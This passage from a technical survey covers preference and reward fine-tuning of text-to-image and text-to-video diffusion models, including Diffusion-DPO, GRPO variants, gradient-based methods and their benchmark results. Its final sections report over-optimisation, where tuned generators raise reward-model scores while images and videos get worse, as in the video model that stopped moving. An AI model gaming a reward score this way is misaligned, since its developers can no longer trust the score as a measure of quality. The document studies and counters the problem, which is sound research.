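| None | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.05 |
| 20% | 0.00 |
| 30% | −0.05 |

Swapping 20% of the labels removed 52% of the improvement over the base model. If each wrong label only cancelled a right one, the improvement would shrink by 40%, so Diffusion-DPO is more sensitive to wrong labels than cancellation alone would explain. Swapping 20% of the labels also lowered SDXL's score from 0.87 to 0.70.

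Zhang and colleagues' remedy, Adaptive-DPO, compares several snapshots of the model during training. It gives less weight to a pair of images if the snapshots rank them in the opposite order from the label, or if the ranking fluctuates between snapshots. This can catch labeling mistakes, but it also gives less weight to the sincere choices of people with unusual taste, which Zhang and colleagues include among the "minority" labels.

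*DenseDPO* (2025) tested how label noise affects video generation. Training on half of the labels worked clearly better than training on all of them with 40% swapped. A simple count of right and wrong labels predicts this, because after 40% are swapped, the right labels outnumber the wrong ones by only 20% of the total.

A developer can also have a vision-language model label the pairs, but its errors are systematic. On Pick-a-Pic, Qwen2.5-VL tends to favour coherent content and consistent style and gives too little weight to photorealism, according to Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models*. They train on machine labels for all pairs and correct them with human labels for a random subset. For a pair with a human label $z$, the target is

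$$\hat g + \frac{n}{n_h}\,(z - \hat g)$$

where $\hat g$ is the machine's label, $n$ the number of pairs and $n_h$ the number with human labels. Suppose people have labelled a quarter of the pairs. If the machine gives the first image a 70% chance of being preferred and the person chose the second, the target is 0.7 − 4 × 0.7 = −2.1, a strong push towards the second image. The exaggeration makes up for all the pairs that no person has checked. On average the loss then equals the one with human labels everywhere, however poor the machine is, though large corrections make training noisier. With a quarter of the human labels, the method came close to training on all of them.

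Even perfect labels may not fit the Bradley–Terry formula. Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Towards General Preference Alignment*, point out that preferences can form a circle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of scores can represent. Their method instead trains the model to win comparisons against its own previous version.

### Single labels, another divergence and scored groups

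In the original evaluation, Wallace and colleagues found that human judges preferred images from SDXL tuned with Diffusion-DPO to those from the untuned SDXL. Later methods change the labels, the loss or both.

Diffusion-KTO needs only a good or bad label for each image, and maximises a measure of utility calculated from those labels. Developers can therefore use ratings of single images and don't have to show people two images for the same prompt.

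DMPO, Li and colleagues' method, keeps the pairs but reverses the KL divergence. They show that Diffusion-DPO approximately minimises the divergence from the ideal distribution to the model's, which heavily penalises the model for missing any kind of image people like. DMPO minimises the divergence from the model's distribution to the ideal one, which penalises the model for producing images people don't like. In a toy test with points in a plane, the preferred data formed two clusters in a ratio of 6 to 4. Diffusion-DPO spread its output fairly evenly, while DMPO concentrated on the larger cluster. Li and colleagues regard this as more precise alignment, but the smaller cluster was also preferred data. In *Generalizing Alignment Paradigm of Text-to-Image Generation with Preferences Through f-Divergence Minimization*, Sun, Xia and colleagues (2025) instead varied the divergence that keeps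 the tuned model near the reference. They also found a trade-off between alignment and diversity, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence balanced the two best.

For a pair with scaled gap $u$, let $q = \sigma(u)$ be the probability that the model in training implies for the person's choice. With a small smoothing constant $\alpha$, DMPO's loss is

$$q\log\frac{q}{1-\alpha} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{\alpha}$$

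With $\alpha = 0.01$, DMPO's loss is lowest at $u = \log 99$, or about 4.6, whereas Diffusion-DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap grows. DMPO changes both the target and the direction of the divergence, so a comparison of the two methods can't separate the effects of the two changes. Its loss also depends only on the gap, so it is the same for all three rows of the earlier example. Fu and colleagues saw the preferred image's error drift upwards under DMPO too. In their implementation, DMPO raised the ImageReward score of Stable Diffusion 1.5 by 0.36, less than half the 0.75 that Li and colleagues report on the same prompts.

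Diffusion LAIR, the method of Wang and colleagues, trains on all the images for a prompt at once. PickScore rates them, and a softmax turns the ratings into shares that add up to 1. Subtracting the average share gives each image a weight $w_i$. With four images and shares of 0.55, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05, the weights are 0.30, 0, −0.10 and −0.20. If $s_i$ is the amount by which the model's error on image $i$ is below the reference model's, the loss for $N$ images is

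$$-\sum_i w_i s_i + \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_i s_i^2$$

Like CRAFT, this objective uses signed weights, but its squared term gives every image a finite target, $s_i = N w_i/(2\lambda)$. The squared term also distinguishes the first two rows of the earlier example. In units of 0.0001, the values of $s$ are 1 and −1 in the first row and −1 and −3 in the second. Both rows have the same weighted sum, but the squares add up to 2 in the first and 10 in the second. They also add up to 10 in the third row, so the penalty discourages the model from improving on both images as much as from getting worse on both.

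Wang and colleagues compared the methods on prompts from the Human Preference Dataset. None of the methods trained on the ImageReward score. InPO, another method in the comparison, concentrates its updates on the latents most relevant to the preference.

| Method | ImageReward, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | ImageReward, SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.31 | 1.08 |
| Diffusion-KTO | 0.68 | – |
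| InPO | 0.81 | 1.07 |
| Diffusion LAIR | 0.84 | 1.13 |

Diffusion-DPO's improvement was 28% as large as LAIR's on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 82% as large on SDXL, so the choice of method mattered much less for the stronger base model. LAIR also raised the GenEval score from 42.4 to 51.4 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 55.1 to 59.2 on SDXL, though SDXL became worse at counting.

The groups and graded scores contribute fairly little. When Wang and colleagues trained the model using only which image in each group scored highest, the method kept about 95% of its ImageReward gain on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Replacing the scores with evenly spaced ranks reduced the gain much more, probably because even spacing exaggerates small differences among the weaker images.

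### Real photographs against damaged copies

A preferred image in Pick-a-Pic may still have distorted details or unnatural colours, because the user only found it better than the alternative. In *When Preference Labels Fall Short*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026) therefore used professional photographs as the preferred images and damaged versions of the same photographs as the rejected ones.

They started with 25,096 photographs from HPDv3, the dataset used to train HPSv3, and kept the 10,475 with above-average colourfulness. For each one, a program located the most eye-catching region, and an old Stable Diffusion 1.5 model redrew that region from the caption, usually with visible flaws. They then dropped pairs whose two versions had almost equal PickScores. From the remaining 4,041 pairs, they kept the 512 whose photographs scored highest. The process took about 52 hours on one consumer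 graphics card. Nobody labelled any pairs, but human preferences still influenced the data through PickScore, which was trained on Pick-a-Pic, and through the photography sites' selection of images.

Training with LoRA had two stages. In the first, the model learned to reduce its error, relative to the reference model, more on the photographs than on its own current output. This objective comes from *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback*, which used 500 high-scoring Pick-a-Pic images as its examples. In the second stage, Chen and colleagues ran Diffusion-DPO on the 512 pairs, using the model from the first stage as the reference model. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, each pair appeared about 500 times.

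| Model | PickScore | ImageReward | HPSv3 | DeQA (technical quality) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 20.65 | 0.16 | 5.98 | 3.70 |
| Diffusion-DPO, 851,000 pairs | 21.03 | 0.33 | 6.80 | 3.78 |
| Photographs, 512 pairs | 21.04 | 0.38 | 7.33 | 3.96 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 22.42 | 0.79 | 10.03 | 4.09 |
| Diffusion-DPO, 851,000 pairs | 22.70 | 0.97 | 10.79 | 3.96 |
| Photographs, 512 pairs | 22.80 | 1.08 | 12.77 | 4.26 |

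For the newer base model, Diffusion-DPO lowered technical quality, which fits the argument that training on pictures from older generators can limit a better model. The advantage of using the photographs is largest on HPSv3 and small on PickScore and ImageReward. However, HPSv3 was trained on the same collection of photographs, so it may simply give higher scores to images that look like them.

The damaged copies contributed less than the first stage did. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the first stage alone raised HPSv3 by 0.85, the second alone by 0.13, and both together by 1.35. Technical quality was the only measure that improved mainly because of the pairs. The kind of damage hardly mattered, since results stayed about the same when Chen and colleagues replaced the damaged copy with a completely new Stable Diffusion 1.5 image made from the caption. Increasing the number of pairs from 256 to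 512 improved results. Adding more helped little, though the extra photographs also had lower PickScores.

The selection affected some scores more than others. With no colour filter, no minimum damage and no choice of the top 512, ImageReward on Stable Diffusion 1.5 was 0.22, below Diffusion-DPO's 0.33. The HPSv3 and technical quality scores were still higher than Diffusion-DPO's.

In a study with 18 participants and 60 prompts, people preferred Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium tuned on photographs to both the base model and the Diffusion-DPO version. The benefit seemed to extend to anime and concept art, where the tuned model beat the base model on 11 of 15 prompts in each style. Against Diffusion-DPO, it won on 9 of 15 prompts for anime and 10 of 15 for concept art. If the two models were equally likely to win each prompt, the tuned model would still win at least 9 of 15 about 30% of the time,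 so its lead over Diffusion-DPO in these styles is uncertain.

The same two-stage method also worked with generated images, and by most scores it worked better than with photographs. Trained on images from Pick-a-Pic, Stable Diffusion 1.5 reached an ImageReward score of 0.67, although its technical quality fell slightly below the base model's. Trained on popular images from the sharing site Civitai, it reached 0.74 and beat the version trained on photographs on all six automatic scores. This suggests that the selection of good examples and the first training stage matter more than whether the images are real. But most of the scoring models were trained largely on choices between generated images, so they may favour that style. Chen and colleagues also asked people to judge only the version trained on photographs.

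## Training against a reward model

With a reward model, a developer can train a diffusion model on its own current output throughout. The diffusion model generates several images for a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the training program changes the diffusion model's weights so that high-scoring images become more likely. The program then repeats this with the updated model. Nobody has to collect images, so the curated material is the prompts and the human judgements behind the reward model. Diffusion-DPO, by contrast, learns from images that other generators made, and CRAFT learns from a batch that the base model made once.

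To improve Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's performance on GenEval, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, chose prompts according to the model's weaknesses. For every seven prompts about the position of objects, they used five about counting and none asking for a single object, which the model already drew correctly 98% of the time. For a second task, GPT-4o wrote 20,000 prompts for signs with specific words. Both tasks used fixed rules to calculate rewards. An object detector counted and located the objects, and another program compared the letters on the sign with the requested ones.

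A reward model scores finished images, and training has to turn those scores into changes to the network that made them. Policy gradient methods need only the score. Other methods also need the score's gradient, which measures how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly.

### Denoising as a sequence of decisions

*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) introduced DDPO, a policy-gradient method that treats every denoising step as a decision. Given the prompt $c$, the step number and the noisy image $x_t$, the model samples the slightly cleaner image $x_{t-1}$. It receives a reward only after the last step.

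Whereas Diffusion-DPO approximates the probability of a finished image, DDPO needs only the probability of each step. That is easy to calculate exactly, because the sampler draws $x_{t-1}$ from a Gaussian around the network's prediction $\mu_\theta$:

$$p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c) = \mathcal{N}\left(\mu_\theta(x_t, c, t),\ \sigma_t^2 I\right)$$

The gradient of the expected reward is then an average over generated images:

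$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x_0, c)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)\right]$$

For a single number in the latent, the network might predict 0.20 and the sampler, whose noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, might draw 0.25. The update moves the prediction towards 0.25 if the finished image scores above average, and away from it if the image scores below average. One draw is weak evidence of what made the image good, so the method needs many images before the useful changes add up and the accidental ones cancel.

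The formula holds only for images that the current weights produced, which would allow one update per batch. To reuse a batch, DDPO multiplies each step's contribution by the ratio between its new and old probabilities:

$$\rho_t = \frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)}{p_{\text{old}}(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)}$$

If an update moves the prediction from 0.20 to 0.22, the ratio for the draw of 0.25 is 1.08. The estimate becomes unreliable when the ratio is far from 1, so DDPO clips it, as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older reinforcement-learning method, does. With an advantage $A$, which is positive for good images and negative for bad ones, and a clip range $\delta$, training maximises

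$$\min\left(\rho_t A,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\delta,\, 1+\delta)\,A\right)$$

The objective stops rising once the ratio exceeds $1+\delta$ for a good image or falls below $1-\delta$ for a bad one, so the step no longer affects the update. If the ratio has moved the wrong way, the gradient still pushes it back.

Black and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 separately for small JPEG files, large JPEG files and high aesthetic scores. At the same number of reward evaluations, DDPO reached higher rewards than repeated fine-tuning with reward-weighted denoising losses. In another experiment, a vision-language model described each image, and the reward was the similarity between the description and the prompt. Results improved even for some prompts on which the base model had never succeeded, such as "a dolphin riding a bike", because the network carried over what it learned from easier prompts.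 Nearly all the images also became more like cartoons, although cartoon style was not part of the reward.

### Comparing images within a group

A mediocre image for an easy prompt can score higher than an excellent one for a hard prompt, so a method that compares rewards across prompts can reinforce the wrong image. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which was developed for language models, compares only images made for the same prompt. Like CRAFT, it calculates an image's advantage as the number of standard deviations between its reward and the group's mean. Unlike PPO, GRPO doesn't need a second network to predict rewards, which saves memory.

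For counting, Liu and colleagues set the reward to $1 - |N_{\text{drawn}} - N_{\text{asked}}|/N_{\text{asked}}$. Four images generated from the prompt "a photo of four giraffes" could receive these rewards.

| Image | Giraffes | Reward | Advantage | Effect on the steps that made the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1.00 | +0.82 | More probable |
| B | 4 | 1.00 | +0.82 | More probable |
| C | 3 | 0.75 | 0 | None |
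| D | 1 | 0.25 | −1.63 | Less probable, with twice the weight of A |

A and B have equal weight even if B is blurred, because this reward measures only the count. C would have had a positive advantage in a group of lower-scoring images. If all four images showed four giraffes, every difference from the mean would be zero, and the model would learn nothing from the prompt.

Every denoising step of an image receives the same advantage, so an early step that produced a good layout gets as much credit as a later one that spoiled the texture. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey, calls this credit assignment problem severe.

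In *DanceGRPO*, Xue, Wu and colleagues (2025) applied the same objective to Stable Diffusion 1.4, Flux and two video models. They used more than 10,000 prompts, 12 images per prompt and a clip range of only 0.0001. When they trained against two reward models, they calculated the advantages separately and then added them, so that a reward with a larger scale wouldn't dominate. Training on a random 60% of the steps gave results close to training on all of them. When they generated up to 256 images for a prompt and trained on only the best eight and worst eight, the reward rose faster per update, but generation took longer.

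Xue and colleagues report that earlier policy-gradient methods became unstable beyond about 100 prompts, and that DDPO always diverged when they applied it to flow models. Black and colleagues had trained on 398 prompts at once, but all were names of animals, and the reward was file size.

### Why a flow model needs a random sampler

Flow-matching models normally generate images with a deterministic sampler. According to *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects* (2026), the only randomness is in the starting noise, after which each latent determines the next. There is therefore no Gaussian from which to compute a probability ratio efficiently, and the sampler never tries alternative steps that might be better.

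Both GRPO papers therefore add randomness to the sampler without changing the distribution of latents at each noise level. In the notation where $z_t$ mixes image and noise with weights $1-t$ and $t$, a step of size $\Delta$ becomes

$$z_{t-\Delta} = z_t - \Delta\, v_\theta - \frac{\sigma_t^2\,\Delta}{2t}\,\hat\epsilon + \sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta}\;\epsilon, \qquad \hat\epsilon = z_t + (1-t)\,v_\theta$$

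The first two terms are the ordinary step. The third subtracts part of the network's noise estimate from the latent, and the last adds fresh noise. Liu and colleagues set $\sigma_t = a\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$, with $a = 0.7$. Halfway through generation, with a step of 0.1, the ordinary step alone reduces the weight of the noise from 0.5 to 0.4. The third term lowers it to 0.35, and the fresh noise has a standard deviation of 0.22. The variances of independent noises add, so the total standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.35^2 + 0.22^2} = 0.41$, close to the intended 0.4. The error shrinks as the steps get smaller.

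With $a = 0.1$, the sampler explored too little and the reward rose slowly. Setting $a$ far above 0.7 added so much noise that it ruined the images, and training failed.

Xue and colleagues also start all images for a prompt from the same noise, so the images differ only because of the random draws during sampling, whose probabilities training adjusts. In their video experiments, using different starting noises made training unstable.

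This particular loss requires randomness in the sampler. *Neighbor GRPO* (2025) keeps the deterministic sampler and replaces the step probabilities with a contrastive objective based on distances between samples.

Sampling takes much of the computation, so Liu and colleagues generated training images in 10 steps instead of the usual 40, and kept 40 steps for evaluation. The 10-step images had visible colour drift and blurred details, but the advantages depend only on how the images in a group compare with each other. Training became more than four times faster and reached the same reward.

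Liu and colleagues raised the GenEval score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 0.63 to 0.95, and its accuracy at rendering text from 59% to 92%, using LoRA and 24 A800 graphics cards. GenEval's own programs generated the training prompts and supplied the reward, so the GenEval score measures exactly what the model was trained on. Liu and colleagues used a KL penalty, as DPOK had in 2023, while Xue and colleagues left it out by default.

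*Flow-GRPO* also compares its method directly with those of earlier chapters, keeping the group size the same and changing only the update rule. One alternative fine-tuned the model on the best image in each group, as RAFT does. Another weighted all the images by their rewards, and a third applied DPO to the best and worst. Flow-GRPO beat all three by a wide margin on both PickScore and GenEval. DPO came second when the images came from the current model rather than the original one.

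### Sending gradients back through the sampler

A policy gradient uses each image's score, but not how changes to the image would affect that score. If the reward model is a neural network, backpropagation can calculate this directly. It carries the gradient from the score back through the reward model and the image decoder to the finished latent, then through the sampling steps to the diffusion model's weights.

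Backpropagating through all the sampling steps can take a lot of memory, because the program has to keep each step's intermediate results until the backward pass unless it discards them and calculates them again. The gradient that reaches an early step is also a product of one factor for each later step. Over 50 steps, factors of 1.1 would multiply the gradient by about 117, while factors of 0.9 would multiply it by about 0.005. Real factors are matrices that vary from image to image, and the resulting gradients can be too unstable to train on.

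Two methods from 2023, ReFL and DRaFT, can send the gradient back through only part of the sampling chain. ReFL, which Xu and colleagues introduced together with ImageReward, stops sampling at one of the last 10 of 40 steps. The network then estimates the finished image in a single jump, the reward model scores the estimate, and the gradient goes back through that one prediction. ReFL stops this late because at higher noise levels the estimate would be too blurred for the reward model to judge reliably. DRaFT completes the sampling and sends the gradient back through every step, or only the last $K$ in a variant called DRaFT-K. *Simple Endpoint Reward Finetuning* (Passaro, Ruscio and colleagues, 2026) describes DRaFT-LV as a further variant that adds noise to the finished image several times and averages the gradients from the final step.

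Truncation removes information about how early steps affect the result. Early steps still change, because the network uses the same weights at every step, but only as a side effect of training on late ones. The layout is mostly fixed by the late steps, so the gradient can change colour and texture more easily than it can add a missing object. *DanceGRPO* shows that early steps matter, though it used policy gradients. The first 30% of steps contributed disproportionately to the improvement, but training on them alone was worse than training on all steps.

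### Adding noise to finished images again

Two newer methods add reward information to ordinary diffusion training. Because this training uses finished images with added noise, the methods don't need to store a sampling path or send gradients back through it.

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionNFT*, use only the score. They subtract the group's mean from each reward, scale the difference and convert it to a number $r$ between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for an average image. This number plays the part of the acceptance rate in the reweighting formula. Training only on accepted images would be a form of filtered fine-tuning, and Zheng and colleagues found that it made the model collapse. Their loss uses the rejected share as well:

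$$r\,\lVert v^+ - v\rVert^2 + (1-r)\,\lVert v^- - v\rVert^2$$

$$v^+ = (1-\beta)\,v_{\text{old}} + \beta\, v_\theta, \qquad v^- = (1+\beta)\,v_{\text{old}} - \beta\, v_\theta$$

Here $v$ is the true velocity for the image and its added noise, $v_{\text{old}}$ is the prediction of the model that generated the image, and $v_\theta$ is the prediction of the model being trained. With $\beta = 1$, $v^+$ equals $v_\theta$, and $v^-$ is the reflection of $v_\theta$ through $v_{\text{old}}$. Fitting $v^-$ to a bad image therefore pushes $v_\theta$ away from that image.

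For a single image, the loss is lowest at $v_\theta = v_{\text{old}} + (2r-1)(v - v_{\text{old}})/\beta$. If $\beta = 1$, the old prediction is 0.2 and the true value is 0.5, the target is 0.44 for an image with $r = 0.9$, 0.2 for $r = 0.5$, and −0.04 for $r = 0.1$. A low-reward image therefore has a finite target, unlike in CRAFT's signed loss.

DiffusionNFT works with any sampler, including deterministic ones, and stores only the finished images. Zheng and colleagues also trained and tested without classifier-free guidance, which avoids a second network run at each step. Without guidance, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium starts at 0.24 on GenEval. DiffusionNFT raised this to 0.98 within 1,000 training steps, whereas Flow-GRPO needed guidance and more than 5,000 steps to reach 0.95. Across four tasks, Zheng and colleagues report that their method was 3 to 25 times as efficient as Flow-GRPO. *MeanFlowNFT*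 (2026) extends the method to models that predict the average velocity over an interval instead of the velocity at one moment.

Simple Endpoint Reward Finetuning (SERF), published in November 2026, uses the reward's gradient. One training round works as follows.

1. The current model generates a batch of images with an ordinary deterministic sampler.
2. The program calculates the gradient of the reward at each finished latent $x_0$, without going back through the sampler.
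3. It adds fresh noise to each latent at several noise levels, choosing low levels more often.
4. At each noisy latent $z_t$, it trains the network to predict the reference model's velocity, shifted by the reward gradient.

The loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert v_\theta(z_t, t, c) - v_{\text{ref}}(z_t, t, c) + \nabla R(x_0)\rVert^2\right]$$

where $R$ is the reward multiplied by a chosen strength. The sampler moves against the velocity, so subtracting the gradient from the velocity moves the latent towards a higher reward. The reference model's velocity is part of the target, which keeps the tuned model from drifting without limit.

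In its last step, SERF skips a correction that an exact method would make. A small change to a noisy latent doesn't produce the same change in the finished image, so an exact method would correct the gradient for everything the sampler does in between. Passaro and colleagues measured how well the uncorrected gradient matched an estimate of the correct direction on the untuned model, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. With about 15% noise in the latent, a single gradient scored below 0.1, while an average over 16 possible finished images scored about 0.3. The network learns something closer to the average, because many images pass through similar noisy latents. But 0.3 is still a rough match, and the case for the method depends mostly on its results.

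Passaro and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore with five gradient-based methods. To compare side effects at a similar reward, they selected versions with PickScores near 23.4. Every method used LoRA and four GH200 graphics cards. VGG-Flow trains an extra network to correct the gradient. Like SERF, RSM uses the gradient from the finished image, but RSM applies it to latents from the sampling path. FID here measures the distance from the base model's images for the same prompt.

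| Method | Seconds per update | ImageReward | FID | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 0.97 | – | 0.128 |
| DRaFT-LV | 32.6 | 1.04 | 221 | 0.063 |
| VGG-Flow | 127.1 | 1.09 | 181 | 0.102 |
| Adjoint Matching | 73.3 | 1.43 | 192 | 0.059 |
| RSM | 9.0 | 1.15 | 173 | 0.097 |
| SERF | 8.9 | 1.21 | 145 | 0.095 |

SERF stayed closest to the base model, but its images for a given prompt were still about a quarter less varied. Adjoint Matching improved ImageReward, which none of the methods trained on, by almost twice as much as SERF did, but lost more than half of the base model's diversity. SERF and RSM use the same amount of compute per update, so SERF's advantage over RSM comes from the way it trains. When Passaro and colleagues changed only the source of the noisy latents, adding fresh noise gave clearly better results than using the sampling path.

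A full SERF run of 300 updates took about three GPU-hours. Adjoint Matching needed about 13 times as much training time to reach the same improvement in HPSv2.1. SERF also worked with five sampling steps instead of ten, which cut each update to 6.6 seconds.

### Choosing between scores and gradients

The methods differ in what they need from the reward and in how much of the sampling path they use.

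| Method | Needs the reward's gradient? | Where it trains |
|---|---|---|
| DDPO, Flow-GRPO, DanceGRPO | No | Steps of a random sampling path |
| ReFL, DRaFT-K | Yes | The last steps of the path |
| DiffusionNFT | No | Finished images with fresh noise |
| SERF | Yes | Finished images with fresh noise |

The papers don't report the compute per update in a common unit, but their settings allow a rough count. For each image, Flow-GRPO runs 10 sampling steps and trains on all 10. DanceGRPO runs 25 steps for Flux and trains on 15. SERF runs 10 and trains on four noisy copies, with one reward gradient per image. Guidance and the reference model add further network runs. On this count, SERF's training phase is less than half as long as Flow-GRPO's. The number of images needed to reach a given reward matters more, though, and methods that use only the reward score usually need many, because each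 image gives them a single number rather than a gradient.

*DanceGRPO* compares policy gradients with ReFL on the same base model, Stable Diffusion 1.4. Xue and colleagues ran all the methods themselves, training once with HPSv2.1 as the reward and once with CLIP similarity.

| Method | HPSv2.1 after training on it | CLIP score after training on it |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.239 | 0.363 |
| DPO, with newly generated pairs | 0.241 | 0.367 |
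| DDPO | 0.297 | 0.381 |
| ReFL | 0.357 | 0.418 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.365 | 0.421 |

ReFL achieved about 94% of DanceGRPO's gain on both rewards, so the much older method was nearly as good at raising the score when the reward was differentiable. The table covers only the scores that the models trained on, so it doesn't show which method produced better pictures.

For newer models, a comparison has to combine results from two papers. Flow-GRPO and SERF both tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore and tested it on DrawBench, a set of varied prompts. Flow-GRPO raised PickScore from 22.34 to 23.53 and ImageReward from 0.87 to 1.28. SERF raised them from 22.32 to 23.37 and from 0.83 to 1.08. The two teams used different numbers of sampling steps, and Passaro and colleagues deliberately selected a version with a PickScore near 23.40, so SERF could have scored higher. They compared SERF only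 with other gradient-based methods. Running it against Flow-GRPO or DiffusionNFT with equal computing time would settle whether its speed is an advantage over them too.

The choice of reward can matter more than the choice of optimiser. On a subset of GenEval, tuning with SERF on PickScore raised the score from 63% to 69%, while Flow-GRPO reached 95% and DiffusionNFT 98%. Those two methods trained on GenEval's own reward, which counts detected objects and has no useful gradient. A developer who wants correct counts or spelling can write a rule that scores them and train on that score with either method. Using ReFL, DRaFT or SERF would first require a differentiable network that judges counts or spelling as reliably as the rule does.

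## When the score rises and the images get worse

Reward training can raise a model's reward score while making its images look worse to people. Researchers call this over-optimisation, or reward hacking. *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured it on FLUX.1-dev, tuned with HPSv2.1 as the reward. Trained annotators rated images for 500 prompts on a four-level scale from "fail" to "excellent".

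| Model | HPSv2.1 (trained on) | ImageReward (held out) | Excellent realism | Excellent overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.289 | 1.115 | 8.2% | 5.3% |
| Tuned with ReFL | 0.298 | 1.195 | 5.5% | 3.1% |
| Tuned with DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 1.218 | 5.3% | 3.7% |

PickScore and an aesthetic predictor's score also rose for both tuned models. This meant that four scores had risen, including three that were not used in training, but the annotators did not think the images had improved.

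*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition, in which a reward is hackable if some model that maximises it has lower true quality than the base model. A model whose quality rises and then loses half of that gain has over-optimised in the ordinary sense, but doesn't meet this condition.

### Telling it apart from similar problems

Three other problems can accompany over-optimisation or occur without it, and each needs its own test.

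| Problem | Test |
|---|---|
| Over-optimisation | At several points in training, have people compare the tuned model's images with the base model's, without seeing the scores |
| Overfitting to the curated images | Hold back some curated images, then check whether outputs lie closer to the training images than to the held-back ones |
| Loss of diversity | Make many images for one prompt and average the distances between them |
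| Forgetting of concepts | Test skills and subjects that the training didn't target, before and after |

A model that trains only on its own fresh output cannot overfit, because it has no fixed set of images to copy, but it can still over-optimise the score.

*Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (Passaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measures diversity by generating 64 images per prompt and comparing them with each other using DreamSim, a network trained to match human judgements of similarity. Identical images would score 0. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scored 0.302 on GenEval prompts, and a version tuned to 95% accuracy with Advantage Weighted Matching scored 0.095. Each of those near-identical images may be good, so a scorer that rates one image at a time can't detect the loss of diversity. When Liu and colleagues trained on PickScore without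 a KL penalty, image quality held up but diversity collapsed. Even a perfect reward would reduce diversity somewhat, because training shifts probability towards the images with the highest reward.

Results from He and colleagues include a likely case of forgetting. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to draw legible text, with no KL penalty. Text accuracy rose from 0.58 to 0.93 in 600 steps, while the GenEval score, which the training didn't target, fell from 0.63 to 0.52. However, GenEval relies on an object detector and the tuned model's pictures were noisy, so some of the drop may come from objects that the model still drew but the detector missed.

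### Why fixed scorers fail outside their training data

A reward model is trained on a limited set of compared images and must extrapolate when scoring images unlike them. It overrates some of these and underrates others, but reward training favours the overrated ones. Suppose 1,000 images are equally good and the reward model's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1. The top-scoring image will be overrated by about 0.32 on average. As training makes overrated images more common, the diffusion model's outputs move further from the data on which the reward model was reliable.

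Some scoring errors are well known. According to Shen and colleagues, HPSv2 favours reddish images, PickScore purple ones and ImageReward overexposed ones, and reward models tend to prefer smooth pictures with little detail. Neupane, Adhikari and colleagues (2026) point out in *iADD* that CLIP can give a high score for "chicken playing chess" to a picture of cooked chicken beside a chessboard. A rule-based reward that reads the letters on a sign also ignores the rest of the picture, and He and colleagues found that training on it produced blurred backgrounds and visual artefacts.

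### A video model that stopped moving

*CORE* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026) tracks over-optimisation step by step in Wan2.1-T2V-1.3B, a text-to-video model. Su and colleagues trained a reward model on preference pairs, froze it, and then trained the generator to raise the reward model's score. The reward model scores noisy latents directly, so the videos don't have to be decoded. It also uses features from inside the generator's own network. This gives the reward gradient a short path to the generator's weights, so the generator can learn to exploit the reward model very quickly.

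Without an ordinary denoising loss, the score climbed to about 0.95 within about 20 updates. The videos began to blur around step 15, showed grid-like artefacts by step 24 and had collapsed by step 100. Adding a denoising loss on real videos slowed the decline in video quality.

| Step | Reward | Motion | Image quality | Subject consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.636 | 68.06 | 67.91 | 96.35 |
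| 500 | 0.673 | 54.17 | 67.07 | 97.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.742 | 27.78 | 64.23 | 97.59 |

The motion score, which is the share of test videos in which the benchmark detects movement, fell from 49 of 72 to 20 of 72. Subject consistency rose because a subject that never moves looks the same in every frame, so a developer who tracked only that measure would have seen an improvement. The spread of the generated videos in the reward model's features also fell, from 1.16 times that of real videos to 0.74 times.

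The frozen scorer was already unreliable before any generator training. At the noise level that Su and colleagues examined, it scored generated videos 0.666 on average and real ones 0.551. After 1,000 training steps, the averages were 0.781 and 0.540.

In another anchored run, motion was almost unchanged at step 500, but image quality had dropped to 60.01. Yet another anchored run showed no clear rise in reward over 2,500 updates. The anchor prevented a rapid collapse, but the kind of damage that followed varied between runs.

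### Updating the scorer along with the generator

Su and colleagues' remedy, CoRe, keeps retraining the reward model on what the generator currently produces. Each round has two parts.

1. With the generator frozen, the reward model takes ten training steps. It learns to score a preferred real video above the generator's latest output, and also above a real video of lower quality. The second comparison keeps it from learning only to tell real from generated.
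2. With the reward model frozen, the generator takes one step. Its loss raises the score only until it matches that of a real video for the same prompt. Two further terms pull the generated video's features towards the real one's and apply the denoising loss to real videos.

The full method raised the motion score from 68.06 to 86.72 and the average of six quality measures from 81.38 to 84.05. But image quality fell to 64.40, almost as low as after 1,000 steps of training against the fixed reward, and subject consistency fell to 92.89. The total score on the complete VBench benchmark rose from 83.96 to 84.92. Training took about eight GPU-hours.

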